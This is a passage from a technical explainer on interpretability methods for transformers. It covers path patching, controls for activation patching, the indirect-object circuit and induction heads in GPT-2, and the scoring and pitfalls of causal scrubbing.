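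In a GPT-2 experiment in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues got different results depending on how they changed a head's input. Given prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", the model continued with a number 88.1 percent of the time. This fell to 82.5 percent when they added random noise to the number that head 5.6 read (layer 5, head 6, both counted from zero), but stayed at 88.0 percent when they gave the head a different number instead. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number. Someone using noise to find the heads that use the number's size would have included this one by mistake.

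The patched positions determine which of the induction head's inputs the test covers. The previous-token head writes at positions 2 and 4, but in our example only its output at position 2 affects the key at B, and only its output at position 4 affects the query. A patch that replaced its output at both positions, for every input of the induction head, would be as ambiguous as removing the previous-token head.

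Researchers also have to decide which components to freeze between sender and receiver. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLPs, so their "direct" effect includes information that an MLP transformed on the way. Freezing the MLPs too would leave only what the receiver reads straight from the sender. In a deep model, this could miss a real route in which an MLP has to convert the information into a form the receiver can use. Freezing nothing would also count indirect routes through other heads.

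Copying a counterfactual signal into the original run tests whether the original signal was necessary, while copying the original signal into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Under the key-route account, putting the label "A" back at position 2 of D B C A should raise the weight on B from 0.25 to 0.95. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, since a signal can be sufficient but unnecessary if another component carries the same information.

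The attention weight is the most direct measure of where a head attends, although saturation can hide a change in the attention score. It can't detect a change in the value, which doesn't affect the attention pattern. Detecting that change requires an output measure such as the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus that for a wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. A change that raises both raw scores equally doesn't affect it. The loss depends on the probability of the correct token, and therefore on every competing token, so it is suitable for ordinary text but less specific to one comparison.

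### Controls

Replacing part of a key might disturb a head whatever the replacement contains. Three controls can detect this.

The most common control replaces the output of an unrelated sender. *The Key Handoff* (2026) compares chosen sets of eight heads with random sets of the same size in hybrid language models. In one model, the chosen set had a larger effect than all 63 random sets, which gives a p-value of 1/64, the smallest possible with 63 comparisons. But random heads are a weak control, because many of them write little that the receiver reads. For an induction head, a second previous-token head would be a stricter control, as would any head that makes an equally large change to the key.

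Another control patches an unrelated position, which must be one where the sender's output changes. The label at position 3 is "B" in both A B C A and D B C A, so replacing it would have no effect under any account. In D B E A, the label at position 4 changes from "C" to "E". Patching the key there should leave the weight on B near 0.95, and a large drop would suggest that the patch causes general damage.

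The last control uses a prompt that changes the repeated token but not its positions. In D B C D, the two D's stand where the two A's stood. A pointer sent from this prompt would still be "position 1", so replacing the position signal in the query should have no effect. If attention does leave B, the sender was probably passing on the token's identity. In one control, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies the same idea to rules by taking activations from a prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. Any effect that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on particular tokens.

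### A different predicted answer for each input

The best tests predict a specific wrong answer for each route. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a model that reads images and text. Each image had four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and the model answered questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers paired a source run with a target run. The two images had the same four shapes in different orders and eight different letters in total, and the two questions named different shapes. The researchers then copied parts of selected heads from the source run into the target run, at the word that names the shape.

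If the query holds the requested shape, replacing it should make the model answer the source's question about the target's image. If the keys hold the layout, replacing them should make the model attend to the place where the source image had the target's shape. Replacing both should make the model attend to the panel that was correct in the source run, where it would still read the target's letter.

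| Replaced from the source run | Predicted answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Letter in the source's requested shape, in the target's image | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | Target's letter where the source image had the target's requested shape | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of 10 heads | Target's letter in the source's correct panel | 95.0% |
| Image values of 16 heads | No change | 95.4% |

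Random heads from the same layers changed the answer in at most 0.1 percent of cases. Gandikota and colleagues used 200 pairs to choose the heads, 100 others to choose how many to include, and 500 more for the reported results. The unchanged answers in the last row show that these heads don't copy the letter. They find its location, and later heads read it.

The query result is less clean than the others because replacing the queries sent the model to the source's panel in 8.1 percent of cases, as if the queries already held a location. This is probably because the selected heads span several layers, so a later head can read a location that an earlier one has found. When Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads by how much each moved the request but not the location, they needed 128 heads, which moved the request in 94.5 percent of cases and the location in none. Replacing a whole query identifies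 the input through which information enters, but it mixes the contributions of all earlier components, so we still need path patching to identify which component sent the information.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) makes a coarser separation, between where a head attends and what it copies. It can't separate the query from the key, because both shape the attention pattern. Write $\alpha_1$ and $V_1$ for a head's attention pattern and values in one run, and $\alpha_2$ and $V_2$ for those in another. Copying only the pattern into the second run gives $\alpha_1 V_2$, so the head attends to the same positions as in the first run but copies the second run's content. Copying its whole output gives $\alpha_1 V_1$. The prompts make these two cases produce different answers.

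### Replacing keys and values together

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, patched keys and values together. They trained transformers to find digit D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. An obvious way to compute this is to divide N by $B^D$, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. At the token that holds D, linear predictors recovered $B^D$ from the model's activations almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

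If the model followed these steps, the token holding D might send $N/B^D$ to the positions that produce the answer. In every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values at that token with those from a donor prompt, but only for attention from the answer positions. They did not intervene on the answer positions' queries. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the model gave its original answer every time. When it differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So although the token's stream contained information about N and B, nothing that depended on either affected the answer through this route.

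This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the key from that of the value. D could be carried by the donor's key, which may change how strongly the answer positions attend to the token, or by the donor's value, which may change what they copy from it. The value seems more likely to me, because the answer positions can find the token by its place in the prompt and then need its content. To distinguish the two, one further patch would replace only the values and hold the attention weights fixed, and another would replace only the keys.

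Darade and Thorat wanted to know what information leaves the token, and the joint replacement is enough for that. It wouldn't be enough for an induction head, because a joint replacement that makes the model predict another token could have changed either where the head attends or what it copies.

### A route through the query: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two names is repeated. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John". Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred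 twice.

The analysis worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct path from each head to the output identified three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that promote the correct name. These name mover heads attend mainly to Mary and copy what they attend to, but this result does not explain why they attend to Mary rather than John.

Wang and colleagues then patched the path from each earlier head into the name movers' queries at the end of the sentence. Patching significantly lowered the logit difference for four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which are the inhibition heads mentioned earlier. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first John.

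Removing these heads altogether shows roughly how important they are. With everything outside the proposed circuit of 26 heads switched off, the logit difference was about 3.10. Removing the four inhibition heads as well cut it to 0.24. Restoring them one at a time raised it to 1.01 for head 8.10, 0.92 for 7.9, 0.86 for 8.6 and 0.43 for 7.3. These figures combine every route from the four heads, so they don't measure how much of the effect passes through the query.

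Wang and colleagues have direct evidence for the query, but they set aside the key and the value by argument. In their view, the name movers' values appear just to copy tokens, and Mary's key comes too early in the sentence to hold much about the task. The argument about keys is strong for the first two names, because a key formed before John's second appearance can't contain the fact that he will appear again. But the key at the second John could contain information about the repetition, and might help to keep attention away from that position. The experiment establishes the query as a route, but doesn't show that it is the only one.

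### Separating position from token

An inhibition head could reduce the name movers' attention to the token "John", or to the position where John first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on six kinds of sentence. Some used random names but kept their order, and others swapped the first two names, which changes where the repeated name first appears but not which name it is. The table gives the logit difference after each replacement.

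| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position alone was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name. Inverting the token alone halved the logit difference but left the right name ahead. With $S_{\text{pos}}$ equal to 1 or −1 for an original or inverted position, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ equal to 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token, the results are close to

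$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

so position has a little more than twice the effect. These replacements covered the heads' whole outputs, not just their path into the queries. The conclusion that both signals enter through the query therefore also relies on the earlier path patching and on the matching shifts in the name movers' attention.

Replacing the outputs with those from sentences with a longer beginning left the logit difference at 3.57, so the signal isn't an absolute position. Wang and colleagues expect it to encode the distance between the two Johns. *Talking Heads* suggests that it encodes only the order of the names. Its experiments replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of one fixed vector. Multiples at one end of the scale made the name mover avoid the first name, and those at the other end made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. Random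 heads and other directions had no such effect. Swapping two names changes both their order and their distance from the second John, so neither experiment fully separates the two ideas. Adding words between the clauses would separate them, because it changes the distance but not the order.

The queries of such heads can also carry a positive signal. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium and then tested the model on questions about the colours of objects. Many of the same mover heads copied the answer, but different heads wrote to their queries and determined where they attended. When Merullo and colleagues blocked three of these query-writing heads from attending to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 percent to 35 percent, close to chance for three colours.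 Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent.

### The induction heads inside the circuit

The inhibition heads get their position signal from duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which act at the second John. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues used path patching to test how these induction heads find their target. Two earlier heads, 4.11 and 2.2, had a significant effect through the keys at the token after the first John. On random text, these are the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they ran the same test on the queries at the second John.

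This result favours the key-route account over the pointer that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. The test could have detected a pointer, because the counterfactual prompts contain no repeated name, so a duplicate-token head would have no earlier position to copy. But the circuit includes three duplicate-token heads, and Wang and colleagues patched one sender at a time. If all three heads sent the same pointer, replacing one might have changed little. The result also covers only a few induction heads on one type of sentence, so other heads in GPT-2 may use a pointer.

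### Prompts outside the published algorithm

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as an algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. If both names occur twice, the algorithm has no name left to output. They tested this case by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day", which repeat the correct name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John instead did not cause a similar decline. These results support the algorithm, but it doesn't explain why the model still chose correctly in about three cases out of four when both names were repeated.

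A 2026 comparison used 128 matched pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, John and Mary went to a place such as "Cedar Park", and in the other they went to "Mary Park". The second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4 to 94.5 percent. The duplicate-token heads did respond to the repetition, with an average attention of 0.53 to 0.57 from the second "Mary" to the first.

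The routes explain this better than the three-step algorithm does. The inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second John, so they would have read little of what the duplicate-token heads wrote at "Mary Park". In Wang and colleagues' harder sentences, the inhibition heads also attended to the second Mary, which fits the larger number of errors there. But nobody has patched these connections on the new prompts, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

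Variengien, who co-wrote the 2022 study, also ran a stricter test of the circuit that preserved only the direct connections between its heads and replaced the rest. The model kept 22 percent of its logit difference, with a spread of 64 percentage points. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths, but many other paths matter too.

### Testing a set of paths

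Patching one path at a time can show that it matters, but it can't show that the others don't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. They list the paths that an explanation calls important, replace the input to every other path, and check whether the behaviour survives. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the stream, the output is

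$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the explanation that $f_1$ doesn't use the output of $f_0$, we can replace the $x$ that feeds $f_0$ in $f_1(f_0(x) + x)$ and leave the other three unchanged. If the explanation is correct, the output should stay the same.

They applied this to two induction heads in a small two-layer model, on ordinary web text, and tested the key, query and value inputs separately. Their score is based on the average absolute change in the loss at each token. A score of 100 percent means replacing the supposedly unimportant paths did not change the loss. Zero means it changed the loss as much as replacing everything that passes through the two heads.

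| Input | Paths that count as important at first | Score | Refined version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at B | The token B directly | 64% | Also through first-layer heads that read B | 86% |
| Query at the second A | The token A directly | 49% | Also through first-layer heads that read A | 73% |
| Key at B | Everything through the previous-token head | 53% | Any first-layer head, but only from the token before B | 56% |
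| All three | The simplest key-route account | 28% | All three refinements | 49% |

The 49 percent for the query shows that it depends on earlier heads, contrary to the simplest account. A pointer is an unlikely explanation, because this model keeps position vectors out of the residual stream. Much of the gap closed once the query could receive the token A through first-layer heads as well as directly. Several of those heads attend to their own position, so they supply another copy of the current token. An effect through the query would therefore have been misleading evidence for the pointer account in this model.

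The key's score barely improved, which suggested that tokens before the first A also mattered. Allowing the query and key to use the last three tokens raised the combined score from 49 to 55 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at the tokens where the explanation did worst. One of the two heads also seemed to attend to words that tend to recur, such as names, even when the preceding token didn't match. This requires the key to use information from the attended token as well. Adding the paths from that token to the key raised the score to 73.5 percent.

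The original 28 percent is therefore a poor score for the claim that nothing else matters, but it doesn't show that the key route is weak. The score covers everything the two heads do on ordinary text, including the second job. It also counts every change in the loss as an error, even when the altered model predicts better. In one passage, "Folk" had followed "Newport" earlier. The original model predicted "Folk" again, but the next word was "Jazz". The altered model had a lower loss on that word because it was worse at induction.

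A high score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide by majority vote. An explanation that includes just over half of them would score 100 percent even though it omits the rest.

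## Testing the whole explanation at once: causal scrubbing of induction heads

The test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used is a simpler case of causal scrubbing, a general method for checking explanations of neural networks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*. Both tests replace everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and measure how well the model still performs. When Redwood's team applied causal scrubbing to two induction heads, the standard explanation accounted for only 35 percent of what the heads contributed.

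### From an explanation to a set of replacements

The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. Suppose a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component 1 checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component 2 does the same for the second number, and component 3 computes whether at least one of the checks succeeded. Nothing else in the model matters. This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

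- We can replace a component's activation with its activation on any other input that gives the same result at that step. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), component 1's activations should be interchangeable, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Component 2's should not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. Component 3's should be, because at least one check succeeds in both cases.
- We can replace anything that the hypothesis leaves out with its value on any input at all.

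The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each step it picks a replacement at random from those that the hypothesis permits. For induction, if all that matters about the label at B is that the previous token was A, we could take the label from an unrelated text, as long as it also came from just after an A. After many runs, we compare the average performance with the intact model's.

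The replacements come from real inputs because the claim is that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it. Setting the component's output to zero can test the second claim instead. Suppose a model has learned to use a backup module whenever its main module outputs zero. Setting the main module's output to zero switches on the backup, so the main module looks useless. If we instead replace that output with the one the main module produces on another input, the backup stays off and performance drops, as it should.

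One of the inventors of causal scrubbing, discussing *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 evaluation of the method, recommends treating the scrubbed result as a strong prediction that follows from the hypothesis. A wrong prediction means the hypothesis has a problem, but the hypothesis may still be false even if the prediction is right, because false hypotheses can make true predictions.

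*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory in which an explanation is an understandable algorithm that faithfully simplifies a model's low-level details. In earlier work, Geiger and others tested such explanations by changing a part that was supposed to matter and predicting how the output should change. Researchers using causal scrubbing instead change what shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and predict that performance will stay the same.

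### The model, the text and the score

The induction test used a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. As in the 2021 models, position vectors entered the queries and keys but not the values. The researchers used attention patterns to choose 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads and 0.0 as the previous-token head. Head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token, but sometimes to the current token or the start token.

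The researchers ran the model on web text and scored its predictions only after certain tokens, which they chose by comparing two simple predictors. The first used only how often each token follows another in general. The second also raised the probability that B follows A whenever A had been followed by B earlier in the same text, and lowered it whenever A had been followed by something else. They chose the tokens after which the second predictor did better by at least a small margin. They selected on the current token alone, so the data included places where induction gives the wrong answer. They wanted these cases because they were also trying to explain what determines when the heads do induction.

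The test measured loss, which is more sensitive than accuracy because a model can become much less confident before it makes a mistake. For example, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that GPT-2 Small was right 99.5 percent of the time on an induction-style copying task. Its log-probabilities could vary more than its accuracy, and ablating the candidate heads changed them by 0.41 nats on new examples, or a factor of about 1.5 in probability.

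With everything intact, the two-layer model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers gave the two induction heads a different text and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is the benefit that an explanation of the heads has to account for. The score for an explanation is the share of that benefit which survives scrubbing:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.053}$$

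A loss of 0.160 gives a score of 100 percent, and a loss of 0.213 gives 0 percent. The score can be negative if scrubbing raises the loss more than feeding the heads another text does, and it can exceed 100 percent if the scrubbed model has a lower loss than the original.

The hypotheses about induction specified which paths through the model mattered but not what any activation meant, although causal scrubbing allows both. For each text, the researchers took all the replacement values from one other text, which made the experiments easier to compare.

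### How the standard explanation did

The researchers split the key-route account into three claims and tested each one separately before testing them together.

For the key, they kept only what head 0.0 copied from the token one position back. They took everything else in the key from the other text, including how strongly the head attended to that token. This test is strict because the key at B then contains nothing about the real text except B's position and which token came before it. It recovered 79 percent.

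Restricting the value to the embedding of the token at B recovered 90 percent. Restricting the query to the embedding of the current token recovered 51 percent. With all three restrictions in place, the share recovered fell to 35 percent.

The disputed part of the explanation largely held. Most of the benefit survived when the key contained only the identity of the previous token, as the key-route account predicts. The biggest failure was in the assumption that the query needs nothing from earlier heads, which had seemed too obvious to need defending. Removing their contribution to the query eliminated about half the benefit.

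The restriction on the query combined two claims, that the query contains the current token and that it gets this token straight from the embedding. The 51 percent shows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but not which, so the query may still match on A. The experiment that gave 79 percent left the query and value untouched, so the missing fifth also enters through the key, from other heads or other tokens.

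### Four refinements

The researchers then relaxed the explanation in steps. The table gives the percentage recovered when they restricted each input alone and when they restricted all three together. The last column is the product of the three separate scores.

| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 | 36 |
| 1. Average attention of all layer-0 heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 | 63 |
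| 2. Last three tokens in query and key | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 | 77 |
| 3. Four layer-0 heads run normally | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 92 |
| 4. Three of those heads reduced to reading the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 | 86 |

The product is within about a point of the joint score in every row. Each imperfect input seems to preserve a fixed fraction of the benefit left by the others, so these results don't suggest an additional failure that appears only when the three claims are combined. By the same arithmetic, the standard explanation would have scored about 71 percent (0.79 × 0.90) if its account of the query had been perfect.

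**Average attention.** The first refinement kept the extra copies of the current token that layer-0 heads write when they attend to their own position. For the query and value, the input each layer-0 head read from the current position came from the real text. For the key, the input each head read from the previous position did. The attention weights still came from the other text, so their response to context couldn't improve the induction heads' performance. This change alone raised the joint score from 35 to 62 percent.

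The second refinement let the query and the key use the current token and the two before it, so an induction head could match on more than one token. The head could also use the token at B to favour some targets over others. Of the sets of positions the researchers tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. The joint score rose to 76 percent.

Part of what remained was due to three layer-0 heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) that often attend to every occurrence of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attended to that word and all its earlier copies.

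The averaging used in the first two refinements fails for such a head. Suppose the word has occurred three times and the head gives each copy a weight of one third. In the first layer, the value depends only on the token, so the three values are identical and the head writes the same vector as it would with all its weight on the current position. Now suppose the weights come from another text, where the copies of that text's current token are at other positions, and we keep only what the head reads at the current position. The weight there may be 0.3, so the induction head receives less than a third of the usual signal.

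The third refinement avoided the problem by running these three heads and the previous-token head normally when computing queries and keys. The joint score reached 91 percent, but the researchers were less happy with this version because it explains less, and an explanation in which everything matters would automatically score 100 percent. Four of the eight layer-0 heads could now pass on information from anywhere in the text, so the score could have reached 91 percent even if the three heads do something quite different from copying the current token.

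**A more specific claim.** The fourth refinement replaced that freedom with a statement that could fail. If $a$ is what one of the three heads really writes, and $b$ is what it would write if it attended only to its own position, then

$$a = b + (a - b)$$

The researchers took $b$ from the real text and the remainder $(a - b)$ from the other one. If the heads matter only as extra copies of the current token, this should lower the score very little, and the query's score fell only from 98 to 97 percent. For the key they went back to the second refinement, so its score returned to 91 percent. The joint score is lower, at 86 percent, but it supports a much narrower explanation, in which the queries and keys each depend on three tokens in a text of 300.

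This result is also evidence against the pointer account in this model. A pointer was a reasonable suspicion, because the three heads attend from the second A to the first, as the account's first step requires, and they affect the induction head through the query. But in the fourth refinement, these heads no longer read anything from the first A, and the other heads contribute to the query only from the last three tokens. If the first A is further back than that, its position can't reach the query. The query still recovered 97 percent, so the extra signal in it is almost entirely about recent tokens.

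A final variation recovered some of what was missing from the key. Head 0.0 doesn't always attend one position back. In "I've", when the tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an" and at full stops. The researchers used a few rules based on such cases to classify positions as typical or atypical, and took the head's attention only from positions of the same type. This raised the key's score to 94 percent and the joint score to 89 percent. They acknowledged that the rules were crude, since the head's unusual behaviour takes several forms.

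### What the 35 percent counts against

Before sharing the results, the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction heads paper and asked them to guess the scores. The guesses were roughly right, so at least some of them already believed that the standard explanation left out a good deal.

A co-author of the 2021 paper later made a similar point in more detail. The paper had called the two-head circuit the minimal way to build an induction head and had also described heads that match on longer sequences. It had introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was also to be expected. On this view, the refinements make the description of the heads more precise without showing that they do several unrelated things. Similarly, if a neuron labelled a golden retriever detector responds to floppy ears in several breeds, the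 label is wrong, but the neuron still detects one feature. The co-author conceded that a software bug had led the team to misread the particular heads it studied in 2021.

A Redwood Research researcher was harsher in a later review of the work, writing that the results showed induction heads aren't the simple circuit many people had claimed. The researcher also cited the poor scores as one reason the team gave up interpretability research a few months later. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed some explanations of very small models, including one of how a network learned modular arithmetic.

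Much of this disagreement is about which claim the 35 percent result is evidence against. It is strong evidence against the claim that the minimal circuit is the whole mechanism. The guesses are a good reason to think that the original authors didn't believe that claim, although the researchers published only a general remark about the guesses and no numbers. The experiment is much weaker evidence against the claim that a label from the previous token guides the head, because that part scored 79 percent under a strict test. It also doesn't settle whether the heads have one job or several, and a researcher on the Redwood side eventually agreed that the scrubbing results weren't really about that question.

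### What the percentage measures

A few months after publishing the method, one of its inventors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score depends on several choices that have nothing to do with the explanation, so 35 percent doesn't mean that the explanation is about one third true.

The score depends partly on where zero is set. In another experiment, Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, which gave the full explanation a score of 72 percent. On that scale, 100 percent was the intact model's loss of 0.0003, and zero was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers, which works out to about 4.4. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26 percent probability of "balanced", the true proportion, would have had a loss of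 only 0.573. With zero set there, the same experiment scores about −113 percent.

The researchers defended the result by arguing that the scrubbed model was still very confident, so its mistakes greatly increased its loss. They expected that adjusting its confidence would bring the loss well below 0.573. They may be right, but a model can still score 72 percent while predicting worse than a constant.

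The induction experiment has a more sensible zero point, but not a neutral one. Induction heads run on another text still produce output. They may promote tokens from that text, which would make the loss higher than if they wrote nothing. Some of the 0.053 could therefore come from promoting the wrong tokens rather than from losing the heads' useful output.

The score also depends on whether we average the losses before or after comparing them. Suppose scrubbing raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another. The average loss hasn't changed, so the share recovered is 100 percent. In the later test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, both changes would count as errors. That test covered all tokens in the text and used a model of the same design, with the same numbering for the important heads. The query claim scored about the same as before (49 percent against 51). The key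 claim fell from 79 to 53 percent, even though the later version was looser, letting the previous-token head read any earlier token. It is therefore safer to say that the key claim held well for the average loss on tokens where induction tends to help than that it held well in general.

The choice of text can matter just as much. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their three-token explanation on two narrower sets of examples. On examples where induction was useful, the unexplained effect was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so the explanation accounted for about 76 percent. On examples where it was useful to copy an earlier token for any reason, the unexplained effect was 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444, so the explanation accounted for only about 46 percent. An explanation of induction does better on text where the heads mainly do induction, so a score means little without a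 description of the text.

An explanation can also score high without specifying much. On prompts where GPT-2 Small continues a range of numbers, an account in which only two of the model's 144 heads matter scored 72.8 percent, and an account with eight heads scored 98.0 percent. Neither account describes what any of these heads compute. The 86 percent for induction is more informative than that 98 percent because the induction account could have failed in many more ways.

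### False explanations that pass

To find out when the method fails, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applied it to small artificial programs whose workings were known. In the first test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the candidate explanations covered all 24 possible orders. The method did well. The correct explanation had a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for random answers, and explanations with more wrong steps generally had larger errors.

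Another program added up a list of numbers and then mistakenly added 2. The last number in each list was always 1 or −1. According to the false explanation, this last number was irrelevant. Causal scrubbing therefore replaced it at random, with these results:

| Last number | Replacement | Error | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 25% |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Either | Same number | 2 | 50% |

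The average error is 2, the same as for the original program, so the false explanation recovered 100 percent. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a replacement can't improve answers that are already right. Language models make many mistakes when predicting web text. Looking at each example separately would have exposed the problem here.

The method's inventors found that a false explanation can do even better than this. In their example, a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model gains points on average by guessing. In hard rounds, a right answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and gets 0. The two kinds of round are equally common, so the model averages 0.25 points.

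The false explanation is that the model makes its usual guess in easy rounds and gives the right answer in hard ones. In a hard round where the right answer is 1, causal scrubbing may replace the input with any other for which the explanation also gives 1. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore gives the right answer in half of all hard rounds and never gives a wrong one, for an average of 5 points. In easy rounds it answers "I don't know" half the time, which lowers its average there from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall it averages about 2.6 points, ten times as much as the real model, because scrubbing used the explanation's right answers to choose the inputs.

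Other limits matter more directly for routes. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which one a component detects. An explanation that ignores components working against a behaviour may look better than it should, because scrubbing disrupts their opposing effect. The method can also only use replacements found in the data, and web text may contain just one passage with a particular combination of names at particular positions. An explanation that treats a group of components as one step, such as "this part sorts the list", can pass without any evidence about how the group works inside, including which sorting method it uses.

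One of several proposed remedies is to compare the outputs of the scrubbed and original models directly instead of their losses. Opposite changes on different examples could then no longer cancel out. A defender of the average loss objected that this would penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise, even if the aim was only to explain why the model performs well. The reply was that supposed noise might matter on other text, so it's better to know about it. For claims about a route, the case for comparing outputs seems stronger, since an effect on where the head attends is relevant even when it leaves the average loss unchanged.

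Another remedy is to let an opponent choose the most damaging replacements the explanation permits, instead of choosing them at random. In the adding program, the opponent would always replace −1 with 1, and the false explanation would fail. A further proposal is to judge explanations by whether they help people do things, such as find inputs that make the model fail. None of the induction refinements had to pass that kind of test.

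### The indirect object circuit under the same test

Variengien also used causal scrubbing to test Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit, in two versions. The replacement values came from sentences with the same wording but random names. In the more lenient version, all the MLPs worked normally along the circuit's paths, since the original study had made no claims about them. Only the attention heads in the circuit kept their real inputs, separately for each query, key, value and position. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50 percent of the original, compared with 22 percent in the stricter version.

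The original study had reported 87 percent for the same circuit. It replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, which in this case disturbed the model less than values from other sentences did. It also tested a set of heads instead of a set of paths, so a name mover head could receive an induction head's output even if the proposed explanation included no direct link between them. Causal scrubbing cut such links. The 50 percent figure is therefore more relevant to a claim about routes, because an explanation can include the right heads but be wrong about how they connect.

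Variengien became less confident in the explanation but didn't think the scores were low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. The scores also varied widely. In the lenient test, the standard deviation was 57 percentage points over 100 sentences, compared with about 30 for the intact model. With that many sentences, the average is accurate to within about 11 points, so most of the spread reflects real differences between sentences. If the results follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model scored the wrong name higher in about a fifth of the sentences. Variengien suspected that different names activate different structures in the model. If so, no single set of paths would describe the route equally well for every sentence.

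## How a well-run intervention can still mislead

A path patch can give a misleading result even when its sender, receiver and counterfactual prompt are well chosen. It can show no effect from a signal that the head depends on completely, or make a signal that the head never uses appear to control it. These errors usually leave traces in the data, and a few extra runs can often expose them.

### Signals that only work together

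An attention score is the product of a query and a key. Suppose each has a single entry, which is 2 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The original score is 2 × 2 = 4. Replacing either the query or the key with its counterfactual value lowers the score to 0. But if we start from the counterfactual run and restore only the query or only the key, the score stays at 0, because the other entry is still 0.

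A removal test would therefore credit the key with 100 percent of the score and the query with another 100 percent, while a restoring test would credit each with nothing. To see why, write $q'$ and $k'$ for the counterfactual values, and $q' + a$ and $k' + b$ for the original ones:

$$(q'+a)(k'+b) = q'k' + ak' + q'b + ab$$

Removing the query's signal $a$ takes away $ak' + ab$, but restoring it to the counterfactual run adds only $ak'$. Removing the query and key signals separately therefore counts the joint term $ab$ twice, while restoring them separately omits it. With counterfactual values of 1 instead of 0, the score falls from 4 to 1 when we remove both signals. Removing either one alone accounts for 67 percent of that fall, and restoring either one alone recovers 33 percent. The query and key shares thus add up to 133 percent when we remove signals and 67 percent when we restore them.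 Averaging the two tests gives 50 percent each, but only because the average splits the joint term evenly.

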